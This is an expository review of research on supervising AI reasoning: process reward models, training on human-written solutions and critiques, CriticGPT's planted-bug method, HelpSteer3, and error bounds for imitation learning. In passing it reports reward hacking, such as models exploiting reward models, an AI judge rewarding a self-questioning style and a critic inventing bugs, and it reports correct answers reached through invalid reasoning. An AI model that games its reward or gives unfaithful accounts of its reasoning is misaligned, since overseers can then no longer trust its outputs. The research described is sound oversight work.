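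A shortage of good labels still limits process reward models. *R-PRM* (2025) called it an unsolved challenge, and *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it a central bottleneck. Deng and colleagues take labels from inside a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its sub-networks. They noticed that reasoning steps tend to be better when the model is more decisive about where to send the text, so they used this decisiveness to score steps. A reward model trained on these scores beat two others trained on automatic labels in 29 of 30 tests, usually by a point or two, and tied in the other. They did not compare it with one trained on people's labels. The scores contain no human judgment about the steps, and the model can be decisive about where to send the text even when the step is wrong.

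Developers can also avoid labelling individual steps. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that derives step rewards from outcome labels while the model trains. The idea is similar to the proof by Jia and colleagues that a learner can estimate step scores from totals.

An AI judge can score steps during training as well, but it may reward the wrong thing. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found that the trained model often wrote in an informal, thinking-out-loud style. They suspect the judge scored self-questioning as careful reasoning. Using the judge also added about 25% to the training time.

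Many developers don't reward steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that prominent published recipes for reasoning models, including DeepSeek's, mainly reward final answers. The leading American companies publish much less about their training, so their practice could differ.

The same study, from September 2026, shows that checking only final answers can miss invalid reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. The training solutions were all valid and needed at most 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. This share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

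In one of these problems, a manatee's organs are its salivary glands plus its ilea (parts of the intestine). There are 21 salivary glands per manatee and also 21 manatees per marsh, so a solution that adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea gets the right total from the wrong quantity. At 23 operations, about half of the invalid solutions had no formal or arithmetic errors, so a labeller who checked only the sums would have approved them. They failed only because a step used the wrong quantities or named something that wasn't in the problem.

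Some of the correct answers may have been luck, since always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time on these problems. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to leading systems. The direction of the result still supports labeling individual steps, because it suggests that a right answer is weaker evidence of valid reasoning when problems are harder than those in training. Judge models have a similar fault, called outcome-process inconsistency, when they reach the right verdict for wrong or trivial reasons.

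### What a step label leaves out

The labeller who rejected 200,000 = 2⁹ × 5⁴ might have multiplied out the right-hand side, factored 200,000, or seen that the correct final answer was 40,000 and worked backwards from the model's 320,000. Each method would have left the same negative mark, which records the labeller's verdict on the step but not how they reached it.

A reward model trained on such marks might learn to predict them by doing the arithmetic, or by treating steps with several powers in a row as likely to be wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The problem asks for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways for this to happen, one per colour. There are ten, because for each colour Bob has two matching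 balls he could move back. The reward model of Lightman and colleagues accepted the wrong count. A hurried person could miss the error too, so we can't tell from the mistake alone whether the model was checking the count or reacting to how reasonable it sounded.

Step labels are easier to trust because they come without reasons. The fidelity premise hardly applies to them, since a mark isn't an explanation of how the labeller decided, and anyone can check its quality by going through the step again. But the lack of reasons also means that PRM800K's success is evidence for more detailed verdicts, and provides little evidence about whether a model can learn good judgment from people's reasoning. The dataset contains a little of that reasoning, from an early phase that produced about 5% of the labels. In that phase, labellers could write their own next step when every one the model proposed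 was wrong. OpenAI dropped the option because the work was slow and many of the solutions made no progress.

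## Training on reasoning that people wrote out

A written-out solution contains much of what a step label leaves out, such as why the author chose an approach and how one line leads to the next. Researchers have trained models on such solutions mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. These models solve problems rather than judge other people's work, so the results are only indirect evidence about oversight. These experiments are still the most direct tests of the acquisition premise, and most of their results were unfavorable to human-written text.

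### Fifty problems and three rewrites

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which volunteers solved 50 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics, such as finding all whole-number solutions of x² + 2y² = z². The volunteers were students, professors and engineers who had once competed in mathematics. They wrote down their thinking in great detail, with instructions not to imitate the style of AI models. The researchers, some of them at Nvidia, then used supervised fine-tuning to train an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the solutions and tested it on 256 recent competition problems.

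The results were poor, so the team rewrote the solutions three times. The second version had fixed headings, including "But wait..." before an obstacle. The third added easy special cases, as a teacher might for a struggling student. The fourth put the steps in the order someone might discover them.

For comparison, the team trained the same model on QwQ-32B-Preview's solutions to the same 50 problems. QwQ-32B-Preview is a reasoning model, which means it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The table shows how often each trained model was right on a single attempt and how often the most common of its 64 answers was right.

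| Training text | Single attempt | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| People, version 1 (detailed thinking) | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| People, version 2 (fixed headings) | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| People, version 3 (special cases) | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| People, version 4 (order of discovery) | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model in two ways | 7.8% and 10.0% | 18.0% and 15.6% |
| Reasoning model, right answers | 19.3% | 33.6% |
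| Reasoning model, wrong answers | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| None (a larger mathematics model) | 11.7% | 16.1% |

Training on people's solutions seems to have taught the model almost nothing. The same model, untrained, scored 5.4% when the researchers put 20 of the reasoning model's solutions in its instructions. Training on those 20 solutions raised the score to 17.1%, so the quantity of text can't fully explain why training on people's solutions did so little. Length doesn't explain much either, because the human solutions were nearly as long as the reasoning model's.

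Du and colleagues offer two explanations. People usually write up a solution after solving the problem, so they state conclusions before the steps that led to them and leave out the search. The volunteers also wrote in different styles, which may have made it harder for the model to find a consistent pattern in so few examples.

The experiment was small, and QwQ, the reasoning model, had an advantage because it belongs to the same Qwen family as the model being trained. The result may also depend on the size of the model being trained. Even QwQ's solutions didn't help when the team tried versions with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Du and colleagues released all four versions of the human solutions as a dataset, Nemotron-Math-HumanReasoning, and remain optimistic that carefully prepared human reasoning could work.

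### Wrong solutions that taught more than right ones

In Du and colleagues' experiment, the model learned at least as much from solutions with wrong answers as from solutions with right ones. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this more thoroughly in *Shape of Thought*. They had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write up to 64 solutions to each problem in several standard training sets, then sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right. They trained smaller models on the solutions with right answers, the solutions with wrong answers, or the human-written solutions from the same datasets. In some tests, they also had the Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions, telling it to keep them correct and add no new details.

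| Trained model and test | People's solutions | Model's, right answers | Model's, wrong answers | People's, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, MATH | 17% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| Gemma 9B, MATH | 30% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma 2B, GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% | not tested |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 39% | 58% | 59% | not tested |
| Gemma 2B, programming | 22% | 29% | 26% | 28% |
| Llama 8B, programming | 40% | 49% | 43% | 45% |

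In every row, training on the wrong solutions led to higher scores than training on the correct human ones. Some gaps are too small to mean much, since two percentage points on MATH is only ten problems, but the gaps on GSM8K are large. Training on human solutions again added little to what a good prompt could do. Before this training, the smaller Gemma model had already scored 17% on MATH with four worked examples in its prompt.

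A solution with a wrong answer can still contain mostly good reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the Gemma model's wrong solutions and judged that six had only minor problems. They judged that four of ten solutions with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One of these four counts the ways to choose four courses from a list with two mathematics courses, algebra and geometry. It counts the programmes that contain both, then counts programmes with algebra "and another math course", which are the same ones, but still reaches the right total of nine.

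Chandra and colleagues' main explanation is that human text is further from what the model itself would write. They measured this with the training loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next piece of text. For the smaller Gemma model on MATH, the loss started at 0.86 for human solutions and 0.57 for the larger model's correct solutions. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 42% and 57% for each piece of text.

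### Late write-ups or unfamiliar style

Putting the steps of the human solutions in order of discovery didn't help, since the fourth version scored about the same as the others. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the main trouble with human solutions is that people write them up afterwards, because rearranging a finished solution doesn't bring back wrong turns that its author has forgotten. Du and colleagues also found that the phrases people associate with searching, such as "but wait", hardly matter. Deleting the ten most common ones from the reasoning model's solutions only lowered the score from 19.3% to 18.7%. This may be why adding similar phrases to the human solutions helped so little.

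The paraphrasing results are better evidence for the explanation based on style, because the reasoning was meant to stay the same while the wording changed. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, paraphrased human solutions even did better than the larger model's correct ones. However, paraphrasing lowered perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, only from 4.00 to 3.87. A single paraphraser also puts every solution in the same voice, so part of the gain could come from consistency, in line with Du and colleagues' second explanation.

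A familiar style alone isn't enough. Chandra and colleagues also trained the smaller Gemma model on solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. These were about as predictable to the model as the good ones, with a starting loss of 0.59, but accuracy on MATH fell to 8%. When the training data had one such solution for every three good ones, accuracy was 18%, still slightly above the 17% from training on people's correct solutions.

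Models can also learn less from text that is easier to predict. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, trained four models on correct solutions that either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote for about 500,000 problems. The models learned to predict DeepSeek-R1's solutions much better, with a final loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss-120b's, but they solved fewer new problems after training on them. The difference averaged about 5 percentage points for three of the models and 21 for the fourth.

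DeepSeek-R1 often jumped to a new idea before following up the last one, and the models trained on its solutions picked up the habit. Removing the solutions that jumped around most raised the average score by up to 3.6%. The study is good evidence that models trained on examples of reasoning learn the way of reasoning, including its bad habits. Li and colleagues did not study human text, and they looked at the loss after training, whereas Chandra and colleagues emphasised the loss at the start, so the two findings are compatible. Together they suggest that a developer can't choose good training text by its predictability alone.

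*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes a simpler problem, which is that experts write for readers who can fill in the gaps. They write that the quadratic formula gives a certain result, and leave out the calculation that a model may need to do to get there. In the paper's experiments, training a model directly on experts' solutions made it worse. Training a model on its own reasoning towards an answer it had been given also made it worse, because it needed the experts' ideas as well as wording in its own style.

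Overall, the evidence points more to unfamiliar style and missing steps than to the order of presentation. These causes are hard to separate completely, because people who write up a solution after finding it are also more likely to skip steps. The difference matters to developers because they can repair wording and small gaps later, but can't recover a search that nobody recorded.

### How small slips add up

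A more general problem with copying is that mistakes accumulate. Suppose a model copies each step of an expert's reasoning correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of getting 50 steps right in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and go back. If the training examples contain no mistakes, they don't show what an expert does after making one, so one mistake by the model can lead to more.

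The standard analysis imagines a task with H steps, each worth up to one point. In situations that the expert would reach, the copy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, it never recovers and loses every remaining point. The chance that its first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε, so adding up the possible losses gives

expected loss ≤ ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

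With ε = 0.01, a copy could lose up to 12.75 of the 50 points on a 50-step task, and about half of the points on a 100-step task. If it recovered immediately after every mistake, it would lose only half a point on the 50-step task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives Ross and Bagnell's 2010 bound as min(H, εH²), up to a constant. Doubling the task length H can therefore quadruple the loss, until all the points are lost. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves that this quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

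Later theory is more encouraging. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses copying with logarithmic loss, the kind of penalty that supervised fine-tuning uses. Suppose the learner chooses among N possible rules for what to do next, and sees n complete demonstrations by an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, a standard measure of the distance between the copy's behaviour and the expert's over the whole task is at most

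2 × ln(N/δ) / n

The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound, so doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound whether the task is long or short. This is consistent with the older result, which starts from a fixed error rate per step, because enough demonstrations can make that rate very small. But the newer result assumes that one of the rules matches the expert exactly. Christiano's block-stacking robot shows what can go wrong when no available rule does.

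A model therefore needs to learn how to recover from its mistakes. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training on written reasoning, describes how early mistakes grow in models trained on reasoning that only moves forward, and names self-correction as a key difference between these models and later ones. At the same 1% slip rate, an oversight model that writes a five-step critique would have a 95% chance of making no mistakes. But one that checks a long proof or a large code change faces much the same problem as a model that writes one.

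### Where expert reasoning has helped

Copying people's solutions worked reasonably well on the grade-school problems that Uesato and colleagues used. Those problems are short, so there is less room for missing steps and accumulating mistakes.

Hu and Clune's *Thought Cloning* (2023) was an early attempt to train an agent to copy thoughts as well as actions. At each moment, one part of the agent produced a thought, and another chose an action based on it. Training penalised differences from both the demonstrator's thoughts and the demonstrator's actions. The agent learned faster than one trained only on actions, and faster than one with nearly the same design but no training on the thoughts. The design resembles MIRI's plan for the Visible Thoughts Project. However, the experiments took place in a simple simulated world, and a program generated the thoughts. They therefore show that thoughts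 can help when they closely match the actions. The fidelity premise requires evidence that people's written thoughts closely match their actions too.

Mendes and colleagues make the best recent case for learning from human experts. In one experiment, they used solutions to 417 competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. In a second, they trained two reasoning models on 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team.

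Their method first turns each solution into text that the model could plausibly have written. For the reasoning models, the model in training generates each piece without access to the expert's solution. A frozen copy of the same model, which is given the solution, keeps the piece if it assigns it a high enough probability and otherwise generates a replacement. The resulting text fills in skipped steps while following the expert's approach.

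A writer who already knows the result, however, can force the argument to reach it. In one example, the model ignored the irrational part of a number to get the expected answer. Annotators who defend a verdict they have already given can do much the same. To discourage this in the model, Mendes and colleagues used another frozen copy that saw only the key results, without the reasoning between them. Training moved the model towards the copy with the full solution and away from the copy with only the results. When they instead trained the model to reproduce the expanded solutions, it did very well on the training problems but worse on new ones.

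The full method increased the chance of getting at least one right answer in 128 attempts by up to 31%. On graduate-level science questions, with the longest reasoning limit reported, that chance rose from 93.4% to 96.0% for one of the models trained on the proofs, but accuracy on a single attempt fell from 55.1% to 54.7%. Single-attempt accuracy matters more for oversight because a judge usually has no answer key to help it find the one good verdict among 128.

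It's also debatable how far the expanded solutions are still records of deliberation, because the expert supplied the approach but the model supplied many of the steps. *LeAct* (2026) needs no written expert reasoning. A student model generates reasoning that could explain an expert's action, and the method filters that reasoning against what the expert did. In its experiments, the expert actions came from a poker program and a pool of attempts by leading AI models. A developer could try the same with people's verdicts, but would learn only which reasons fit the verdicts, not whether the people had used them.

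### Think-aloud transcripts

Recordings of people thinking aloud should avoid the inaccuracy of late write-ups, since Ericsson and Simon found that people report their thoughts more accurately during a task than afterwards. Until recently, such recordings were too expensive to transcribe and analyse in large numbers. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps and recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24.

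*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta et al., 2025) compared 1,346 human transcripts with about 192,000 pieces of reasoning by 18 models. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning became less coherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know. The models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when it was wrong. Training on human transcripts could teach an oversight model to show its confusion as people do, which would make it easier to supervise because a developer could send the doubtful cases to someone else.

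Models don't seem to pick up this quality from a few lines of human speech. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had a model continue the spoken reasoning of students using tutoring software. The continuations were too coherent, wordy and confident. But the model was only prompted with the transcripts, not trained on them. The studies by Wurgaft and by Li and Kargupta also used their recordings to analyse reasoning, so they don't show whether a model trained on them would reason better. A direct test would repeat Du and colleagues' experiment with think-aloud transcripts in place of written solutions.

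### Learning to reason without human examples

The leading developers of early reasoning models largely avoided the problem of finding written reasoning to train on. In OpenAI's 2024 talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, Giambattista Parascandolo, a researcher on the company's o1 model, said that thought processes are hard to find in writing because people "don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". OpenAI used reinforcement learning to let the model develop its own way of reasoning. On AIME, a difficult American school math competition, the company's earlier GPT-4o scored about 13% and o1 scored 83%.

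DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, without first giving it examples of reasoning to copy. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it started to write "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step.

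This shows that a model can learn to reason well without copying worked solutions at this stage of training, but R1-Zero began as a language model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Its output was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the finished R1 model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning before using reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek found examples designed with human expectations in mind also improved performance over R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) warns that R1's human-like habits may come partly from such selected and edited examples, so those habits are weak evidence that the model rediscovered human reasoning by itself.

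Developers haven't given up copying either. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues, calls training on long written reasoning a crucial foundation for reasoning models. Much of that text now comes from other models, which is consistent with the results of Du and Chandra. Models can learn ways of reasoning by copying, but so far they have learned them more easily from other models than from people.

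How DeepSeek chose which attempts to reward also matters for oversight. It checked answers to mathematics and programming problems with fixed rules rather than reward models, because it had found that a model learns to exploit a reward model during long training. It did use reward models for more general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in that stage, because longer use risked the same problem.

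## Training critics on critiques that people wrote

A critique is an example of the work that an oversight model does, unlike a written-out solution, which is an example of solving a problem. Long before language models could write critiques, researchers tried giving annotators' reasons to classifiers, models that sort texts into categories.

### Reasons as extra training data for classifiers

In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight the passages that showed whether a film review was positive or negative. They deleted these passages from a copy of each review and trained a classifier to be less sure about the copy than about the original. This classifier was more accurate than one trained on the same reviews with labels alone. The highlights contained information that the labels lacked,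 because much of a film review has little to do with the verdict.

Free-text explanations helped less. In *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu and colleagues collected explanations for more than half a million sentence pairs from a natural language inference dataset. Training a model to write both labels and explanations did not make its labels more accurate. In *When Can Models Learn from Explanations?* (2021), Hase and Bansal built an artificial task in which the explanations contained information that was hard to infer from the examples. A model scored above 95% when it could look up explanations of similar cases, and below 65% without them. On three real datasets, including e-SNLI, looking up explanations didn't help. Explanations seem to help only when they contain information the model couldn't have worked out from the examples and labels.

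### Copying critiques and ranking them

A developer can train a model to write critiques by supervised fine-tuning on critiques that people wrote. For the second oxygen list, an annotator might write that respiration consumes oxygen, and the model would learn to reproduce that sentence.

In the other approach, the model writes several critiques of the list and a person ranks them. A reward model learns to predict such rankings, and reinforcement learning then trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. This requires no human-written critiques, and the critic doesn't have to reproduce anyone's wording.

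A critic trained to copy people's critiques is mostly limited to faults that people would have found themselves. Training it on people's rankings of critiques is less restrictive, because people then only need to recognise a fault. Someone who overlooked the error about respiration could confirm it in a minute once a critique mentioned it. However, a rater may also prefer a critique because it sounds thorough, and the critic will then learn to sound thorough.

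### Copying critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the copying approach at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their models summarised one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the story is about a king called Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

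Labellers wrote critiques of summaries, marked whether summaries had any flaws, judged whether the model's own critiques were helpful, and rewrote summaries to fix the flaws. The released dataset contains tens of thousands of these items. A single model learned all the tasks by supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers then asked labellers to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some labellers also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt or edit. These labellers found about 50% more faults than those without help. Most of the additional faults were minor, but some were more serious. The labellers edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used.

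Labellers could have written more critiques with the model's help because they accepted its bad suggestions. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had labellers write misleading summaries and note the flaw they had hidden. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques written with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those written without it. Labellers with help therefore found more real flaws without becoming much less accurate.

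The model caught mistakes that the labellers missed, but this doesn't mean it had better judgment, since a second proofreader can do the same without being better than the first. The model had learned from the same group of people, and raters found human critiques helpful substantially more often than the model's. The labellers also had instructions to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which left more for the model to catch.

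### What a model can detect but doesn't say

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether their models could describe every flaw they could detect. The researchers had a model write two summaries, then chose between them in two ways. In one, they kept the summary that the model itself rated less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model critiqued each summary, people judged how serious the valid faults were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious fault.

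The model's own ratings were better than its critiques for picking summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Among the artificial tasks, ratings also did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and on reading-comprehension questions.

Saunders and colleagues took the gap on summaries as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they don't express in critiques. But they also suggested that a model might recognise the style of a labeller whose answers are often flawed. The model could then rate an answer correctly from its style, without having identified a specific fault to include in the critique. Either way, an accurate score from an oversight model is weak evidence that the accompanying critique gives the reason for the score.

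### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT on people's rankings of critiques instead. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) explains that raters struggle to compare critiques of ordinary code because they may not know which bugs it contains. The researchers therefore paid contractors to plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written.

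After planting a bug, the contractor described it as if they had found it in a code review. They were also supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the planted bugs more subtle. The same contractor then ranked their own description against three AI critiques. Contractors tended to overrate their own work, although they sometimes preferred a model's critique. A reward model was trained on the rankings, and the critic was then trained with reinforcement learning to score well on that reward model.

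Raters used the human-written bug descriptions to check the critiques, but the critic did not learn to reproduce human-written text as it did in the earlier project. The planted bugs and their descriptions seem to have mattered a lot. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better, and agreed much more when the code had a planted bug with a description. Critics trained without planted bugs performed far worse in automated tests.

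McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that helped train it. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs, and raters preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On errors that ChatGPT had made, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The researchers attribute the contractors' results mainly to short reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could still have beaten the model.

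### Invented bugs

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial ones much more often than people did. In one example, a program should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checks whether the file's path starts with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT found this security hole, but it also described opening files only for reading as a possible source of vulnerabilities.

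The two tendencies are connected, because a critique with more comments is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. If each comment had a 10% chance of being false, a critique with four comments would have a 34% chance of containing at least one false comment. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by having the critic write 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

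reward model's score + λ × number of comments

Suppose one candidate has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.7. With λ at 0.05, the shorter one wins by 1.10 to 0.95. With λ at 0.2, the longer one wins by 1.7 to 1.4. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for people who grade training data.

When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, raters preferred the resulting critiques to unaided human critiques 60% of the time. This is no better than the 63% for CriticGPT alone, but the combined critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, so people in this experiment helped more by removing bad criticism than by adding good criticism.

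OpenAI also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. Most of these answers contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person gave a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. The critic was still useful for finding answers that needed another look, though people did not confirm a serious problem in most of them.

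Critiques did not significantly help contractors on a harder test, in which they had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. The researchers suspect this was because they had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique per solution.

### From separate critics to generative reward models

CriticGPT is now mostly of historical interest. McAleese and colleagues tested it on short pieces of code, without access to the rest of the project, whereas OpenAI's later automated reviewer handles real changes to codebases. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes a broader move towards generative reward models. One of these, DeepSeek-GRM, also writes the principles it will use for scoring. Critiques from such models help train another model instead of only helping a person grade it, so there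 may be nobody to delete faults that the critic invented.

### How people wrote the HelpSteer3 critiques

The largest collection of human critiques discussed here comes from Nvidia. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries or regions through two companies. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who reviewed code needed software engineering experience. A separate group covered 13 languages other than English but wrote their critiques in English. Annotators could look up facts online but could not use language models.

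Each annotator wrote two to ten sentences about how helpful an answer was, after reading a second answer to the same request for comparison. Three to five people reviewed each answer. The final dataset covers about 81,600 answers, with three critiques each. Critiques of code were the longest, averaging 519 characters, and critiques of answers in other languages were the shortest, averaging 339.

In one example, the user typed only "tourism marriage", and the model explained what destination weddings are. One annotator called the answer perfectly helpful. Another called it mostly helpful and listed what it covered, without naming a fault. A third also called it mostly helpful, but said some of its points were too generic, such as the claim that destination weddings offer "unique experiences". A model trained to copy these three critiques would have only one example of a specific criticism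 to learn from.

### How HelpSteer3 handled disagreement

When more than three people had reviewed an answer, Wang and colleagues kept the three whose ratings were closest. They dropped the answer if even those three disagreed too much, for example if one rated it perfectly helpful and another only slightly helpful.

This filter removes careless work, but it can also remove the best critique. If four annotators rate an answer perfectly helpful, and a fifth notices that a key date is wrong and rates it slightly helpful, the filter discards the fifth critique. The researchers read some early critiques and found that such outliers tended to be mistaken. Outliers may be mistaken in general but right about subtle errors, which only one careful reader might notice. Developers most need an oversight model to catch those errors.

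The filter also compares ratings without comparing the reasons for them. Two people can both rate an answer as mostly helpful, one because they dislike its length and the other because they found a factual error. In the companion dataset of preferences between the same kind of answers, Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.890, though as with HelpSteer2, they calculated this after removing outliers and disputed pairs. High agreement on ratings or preferences is therefore weak evidence that people agreed on what was wrong.

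The project's instructions also influenced what annotators looked for. Annotators reviewing code were told to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style. A reward model trained only on the resulting code preferences judged 54.8% of coding pairs correctly on a test that counted only correctness, where guessing would get 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect the score was low because the annotators and the test used different criteria. The annotators may have followed their instructions exactly, but a developer who wanted a model to find bugs would need different instructions.

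### The HelpSteer3 critic and editor

To measure whether the critiques were useful, Wang and colleagues trained one model to imitate them and another to edit answers in response to critiques. Other people had written the example edits, using the critiques as instructions, but some ignored the critiques and made the changes they preferred. The researchers examined these disagreements and found that the critics were right more often than the editors. They noted that editors had an incentive to avoid problems that would take a lot of work to fix.

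Human edits usually keep most of an answer, so a model can predict most of the words correctly by copying the original. After supervised fine-tuning, the editing model left about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critiques described clear faults. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good edits over bad or missing ones eliminated this behavior.

The table shows how different combinations improved answers by one of Nvidia's models. An AI judge graded the answers on Arena Hard, which contains difficult requests, and AlpacaEval, which contains easier ones.

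| Critic | Editor | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Nvidia's model, with instructions | Nvidia's model, with instructions | 84.6 | 64.6 |
| Trained on human critiques | Nvidia's model, with instructions | 85.4 | 66.2 |
| None | Trained on human edits | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Trained on human critiques | Trained on human edits | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Trained on human critiques | Trained on human edits, then with reinforcement learning | 87.0 | 62.8 |

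With trained editors, adding critiques raised the score on difficult requests by 1.9 points but lowered it by 3.0 on easy ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted feedback matters mainly for difficult tasks. This is plausible, but the evidence is not strong, because the 95% confidence intervals on Arena Hard extend about 1.5 points either way.

The second and third rows use the same editor, so comparing them best shows the effect of training a critic on human critiques. Replacing the instructed critic with the trained one added only 0.8 points on Arena Hard, which could easily be chance, and 1.6 on AlpacaEval. The score fell slightly on a third test. The critics differed most clearly in style. The instructed critic wrote four or five times as much as the trained one and often asked for more detail, so the edited answers became much longer.

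The trained critic also seems to have learned the annotators' habit of describing an answer instead of criticising it. Many of its critiques suggested no improvement, so the researchers generated extra critiques and favoured those with words like "however", "improve" and "lack". Increasing the number of useful critiques per answer from about two to 16 raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. The best system also tried eight initial answers and used a newer model to choose the final one. It scored 92.7, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's score at the time.

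In a small check, human annotators preferred the best system's answer for 16 requests, the original model's for seven, and neither for 21. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen about 9% of the time. None of these tests directly checked whether the critiques were true, and an editor can improve an answer even after a vague or partly mistaken critique.

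HelpSteer3 remains useful for experiments because it is public and contains several critiques of the same answer. For example, *EnGRICH* (2026) uses it to compare training a model to copy human critiques with methods that reward a model for critiques it writes itself.

### Critics trained on AI-written critiques

Developers can also use people's preferences between answers to select critiques that a model has written. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, had a model write several critiques of each answer, each with a score. They kept the critiques whose scores agreed with people's preferences, refined them, and trained a reward model to write critiques and predict preferences. Training concentrated on the critiques at first and shifted to the preferences later. The reward model was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than ordinary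 reward models and AI judges.

No person had to write a critique, but the method can keep critiques that give bad reasons. On the oxygen task, a critique that gave the first list a high score for its friendly tone could pass the filter because it would agree with the human verdict. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that human critiques can have the same fault, and they cost much more.

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), researchers at Cohere instead gave the reward model another model's critique to read along with the answer. Critiques from stronger models generally improved results, but those from a weak model made some worse. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses no human feedback. It rewards a model partly for writing critiques that resemble its other critiques of the same answers, which raised average scores by 1.3 and 1.6 points for two models. But a model that repeats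 the same mistake across its critiques would be rewarded for that consistency too.

The best reason to keep paying people for critiques is that they may notice faults that models consistently miss. The gains from AI-written critiques don't show whether human critiques of the same answers would have worked better, but the small effect of the HelpSteer3 critic suggests that ordinary annotators' critiques add little to what a capable model can already write.

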